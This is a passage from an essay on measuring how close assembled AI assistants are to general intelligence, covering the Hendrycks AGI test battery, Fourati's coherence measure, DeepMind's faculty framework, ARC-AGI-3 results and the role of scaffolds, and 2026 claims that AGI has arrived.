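Dreyfus and Mitchell have so far been right that successes like Deep Blue and UC would not add up to general ability. Language models can discuss nearly any subject, but their developers did not achieve that breadth by collecting narrow systems. No one built a current assistant by adding more games to Deep Blue or more commands to UC.

Mitchell's third example, GPT-3, was weaker than Deep Blue and Watson. People had called GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, a "step toward general intelligence", and that description has held up much better than those of the other two, because today's far more capable models came from developing the same kind of system further. Krakauer and colleagues give an example of this kind of progress. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers was right 1% of the time, one with 13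 billion 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion 80% of the time, although nobody had added an arithmetic module.

GPT-3's training task, predicting the next piece of text, was narrow, but the text dealt with almost everything people write about. So unlike Deep Blue, which did one thing superbly, GPT-3 started out doing many things, often badly. Later models improved at most of them together. If there was a continuum, it ran from weak to stronger general ability, not from narrow to general ability. Language models therefore bypass the first-step objection more than they answer it. They also got around much of the obstacle Dreyfus had identified by picking up a great deal of common sense from text.

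Someone could still argue that a language model is itself a collection of specialists. Kilov describes current models as vast assemblages of specialised patterns, and some evidence for this view comes from studies of OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which Krakauer and colleagues consider a possible sign of a compact, general idea. But they also cite a later study that concluded the representation amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb.

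If large models work like this too, then a collection of narrow parts can produce very broad ability. But unlike in the hospital's collection, one training process would have shaped all the parts together, using the same data, and no designer would have decided where one part ended and the next began. In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models have since provided a partial example, but their success is little evidence of whether separately built specialists would become general if people joined them afterwards.

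Specialists are still valuable once a system has a general component. An assistant can pass a long multiplication to a calculator, which uses less computation and is more reliable than the language model, as a mathematician does. But the number of tools is a poor sign of progress towards general AI. If programmers spend a month connecting a tenth specialist to the hospital's assistant, the assistant becomes more useful but no more general. It would be much better evidence of progress if the assistant could read the manual of an unfamiliar machine, write its own tool for it and recognise when the tool was giving wrong results.

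## Measuring how far an assembled assistant is from general intelligence

Since the number of tools is a poor sign of progress, evaluators have to measure what a system can do. Psychologists have measured people's abilities for over a century. They give large groups of people many short tests, see which scores rise and fall together, and use those patterns to identify broad abilities. Most major intelligence tests now follow one classification of these abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

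*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to design a test battery for AI. It defines general AI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and leaves out physical skills.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
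| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
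| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from October 2025, and current models would probably do better. But the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only the same two models, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. GPT-5 got no credit for a card-sorting task in which the player has to discover an unstated rule from feedback on each choice. That result is almost certainly out of date, because models that can now discover the rules of unfamiliar games should be able to do this. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from AI Frontiers, names visual processing and continual learning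 as the largest remaining problems.

The battery specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the results by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals. GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of the paper.

### Why totals mislead

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

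The total is an arithmetic average, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric average multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a weak ability lowers the result much more. For an invented assistant that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth, the two averages are

$$\frac{9 \times 90 + 10}{10} = 82 \qquad\qquad \left(90^9 \times 10\right)^{1/10} \approx 72$$

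If the weakest score falls from 10% to 1%, the arithmetic average drops by less than a percentage point, to about 81%, but the geometric average drops to 57%. If the weakest score falls to zero, the geometric average does too.

Neither average suits every purpose, because an assistant's other abilities make up for only some of its weaknesses. It can fix a printer without being able to compare rhythms, but it will have trouble if it forgets which repairs it has already tried, however well it reasons.

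Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between them by using a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the *s* values are the ten scores. With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric average, and negative values of *p* penalise weak abilities even more. Fourati's coherence measure is the mean of all these averages from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%, based on the earlier version of GPT-5's ten scores.

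The 24% is sensitive to how GPT-5's zero for memory storage is handled. A zero would make every average with *p* at or below 0 equal to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. That gives a geometric average of 16%. Using 1% instead would give a geometric average of 39% and raise the coherence measure to about 36%. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish a score of a millionth from one of 1%.

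Fourati also considers a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic average would be 61%, only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence measure would more than double, to about 55%. Most of the gap between GPT-5's 58% average and its 24% coherence measure therefore comes from its score of zero on memory storage.

As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. But the tests are so different that the similarity could easily be a coincidence. The coherence measure is useful as a warning of a serious gap in a profile, but the ten separate scores are still needed to locate it.

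### Comparing a system with a sample of people

The battery compares AI with a well-educated adult without testing any adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fix this. Its framework, developed at Google DeepMind, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An assistant needs metacognition, or knowledge of its own thinking, to recognise when it should ask a question.

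Evaluators would give an AI system a wide range of private tasks that it couldn't have seen in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of these adults that the system outperformed.

Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. By that standard, most people have at least one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one in eleven. A system could therefore fall short on a faculty or two and still be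 as general as most people.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have used the framework only to show profiles of hypothetical systems. They say good tests are lacking for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, which are some of the most important abilities for a help system. They also say that such tests can't replace trying a system on the work it will do, so the hospital would still have to test its assistant in the pharmacy.

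### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests of learning, based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, a system plays simple games on a grid without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what its actions do and plan how to finish each level.

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public took the human tests, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An average person therefore scores well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates 48% for the public games.

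Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly full marks in one of its two set-ups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December scores.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
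| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard scaffold keeps only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The other scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the scaffold around a model can affect its score. In July, the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth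 as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra also show a large effect.

With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. This comparison does not account for cost. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

In a third scaffold, where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the guards would go. Another program checked those predictions against what happened in the game. Nobody had built a maze specialist for it, so this is good evidence of generality. But the human testers had no such tools, so the comparison with people doesn't apply to this scaffold.

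Smaller assembled systems can also score well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. It kept confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together rather than to any one component. However, the system was built for this competition, so its score partly reflects its developer's knowledge of the test.

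ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. They also test learning within a single game, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model would still have the skill a month later. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Do notebooks count?

The gap between the two columns of ARC-AGI-3 scores raises the question of whether any assembled assistant's scaffold counts as part of its intelligence.

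Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up serious weaknesses, and they worry that these workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability". One example is using a very long context window to make up for missing long-term memory. A programmer can load an entire software project into the window, and the model seems to know the project well. But this is expensive, it can overload the model's attention, and it stops working when a task builds up context over days or weeks. Another example is document search, which hides both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any lasting memory of its own experience.

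People also use notes to remember things. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her. If they are right, an assistant's notes may be part of its mind, and evaluators should score the whole system, including the notes.

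Clark and Chalmers set conditions for a notebook to count as part of its owner's mind. Otto always has his with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. A pharmacy assistant comes close to this if it reliably finds its note about the printer's new name, but not if it misses the note because the pharmacist wrote "labels won't come out". Whether the notes count therefore depends partly on how well they work, which evaluators can test.

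Burnell and colleagues also favour scoring the whole system. Developers often don't reveal how their products work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. The human brain has specialised parts too. They accept the awkward consequence that a better scaffold would make the same model more intelligent, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory.

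Crediting a model for what its scaffold does can greatly change how close it appears to general intelligence. Suppose an evaluator gives GPT-5 30% for memory storage because its scaffold can save notes. The battery's total rises only from 57% to 60%, but the coherence measure rises from 24% to about 55%, as in Fourati's example, and GPT-5 no longer appears severely limited by one weak ability.

It makes sense to score an assistant as a whole system, because that is what people use. The contortion argument is a good reason to include tests where the workaround is likely to fail. For example, evaluators could teach the pharmacy's assistant a procedure in January and ask it to carry out that procedure in June, after it has stored thousands of other notes. If it still performs the procedure correctly, it matters much less whether the memory is in the model or in a file.

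### The ten abilities in UC and in a current assistant

Nobody tested UC on this battery, but its design shows which abilities it could attempt. The current assistant in the table combines a language model that handles images and speech with a scaffold that saves notes.

| Ability | UC | Current assistant |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | No, its facts are about UNIX | Yes |
| Reading and writing | Typed questions and short answers about UNIX | Yes, on almost any subject |
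| Mathematics | No | Yes, up to research level |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Adapts a stored plan to a new UNIX goal | Yes, including unfamiliar games |
| Working memory | Keeps track of an unfinished exchange | Yes, especially for text |
| Long-term memory storage | Saves new commands and facts about users | Yes, through saved notes |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Looks up UNIX facts and can tell that some don't exist | Yes, but it may invent facts |
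| Visual processing | No | Yes |
| Auditory processing | No | Yes |
| Speed | Only when answering questions about UNIX | Yes |

UC could attempt tasks under six of the ten headings, and GPT-4 scored above zero on six. UC's six include on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and GPT-4 scored zero on both. Counting abilities alone would make the two systems look about equally general.

UC is far less capable than GPT-4. Its small vocabulary let it read "How can I delete a file?" but not a warranty. It could save a new print command, but not the plot of a novel that a user had described the day before. UC would score at or close to zero on all ten abilities in the test battery, because the tasks come from the whole of ordinary life. The two systems differ mostly in the range of subjects each ability covers, which a list of their parts doesn't show.

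The same caution applies to current assistants. The phrase "through saved notes" doesn't show how much an assistant can learn, since it could describe one that remembers a printer's name or one that learns a new trade over a year.

### Has general AI already arrived?

In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already general AI, despite their many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but still general-purpose. The same year, another group of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general AI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones notes that critics largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

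The claim returned in 2026 with much stronger systems behind it. In an essay titled *2026*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital declared that "AGI is here, now," and pointed to agents that could carry out long tasks. In September, OpenAI announced the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

There is a serious case that current models are already generally intelligent. They can discuss nearly any subject, prove new theorems, finish software projects that take a person a week, and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. No single person has that breadth, and we call people generally intelligent without expecting them to be good at everything. The models' memory problem may not be decisive either, since we don't usually conclude that people with severe amnesia, who can't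 form lasting new memories, have lost their general intelligence.

One objection, which The Next Web's title suggests, concerns the scaffold. It seems fairly weak, because OpenAI's memory features contain no knowledge of the games and OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products. Even without them, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, far more than any model could score six months earlier.

Another objection is that current systems, however broad, aren't good enough at enough things. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* applies a Google DeepMind scale that separates "emerging" from "competent" general AI. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers rated the models of the time only as "emerging". The latest models may have moved up, but the poor results of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's real tasks suggest that large gaps remain in ordinary professional work.

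The objection about lasting learning is the hardest to answer, and the comparison with amnesia doesn't fully answer it. The research firm Forrester accepts that general AI has arrived, but in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* it finds that GPT-6 Astra's ability to teach itself lasts for only one session. A person with amnesia may be intelligent, but a hospital couldn't rely on them to learn the pharmacist's job, and learning new jobs is a large part of what people want general AI for.

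Some definitions of general AI come from companies with a financial interest in how it is defined. Sequoia, which invests in technology companies, admits that its definition is practical rather than technical. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining general AI as a system that could earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that test because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. Aguilera Briones sensibly argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but that an author who profits shouldn't be the only judge of whether a system meets it.
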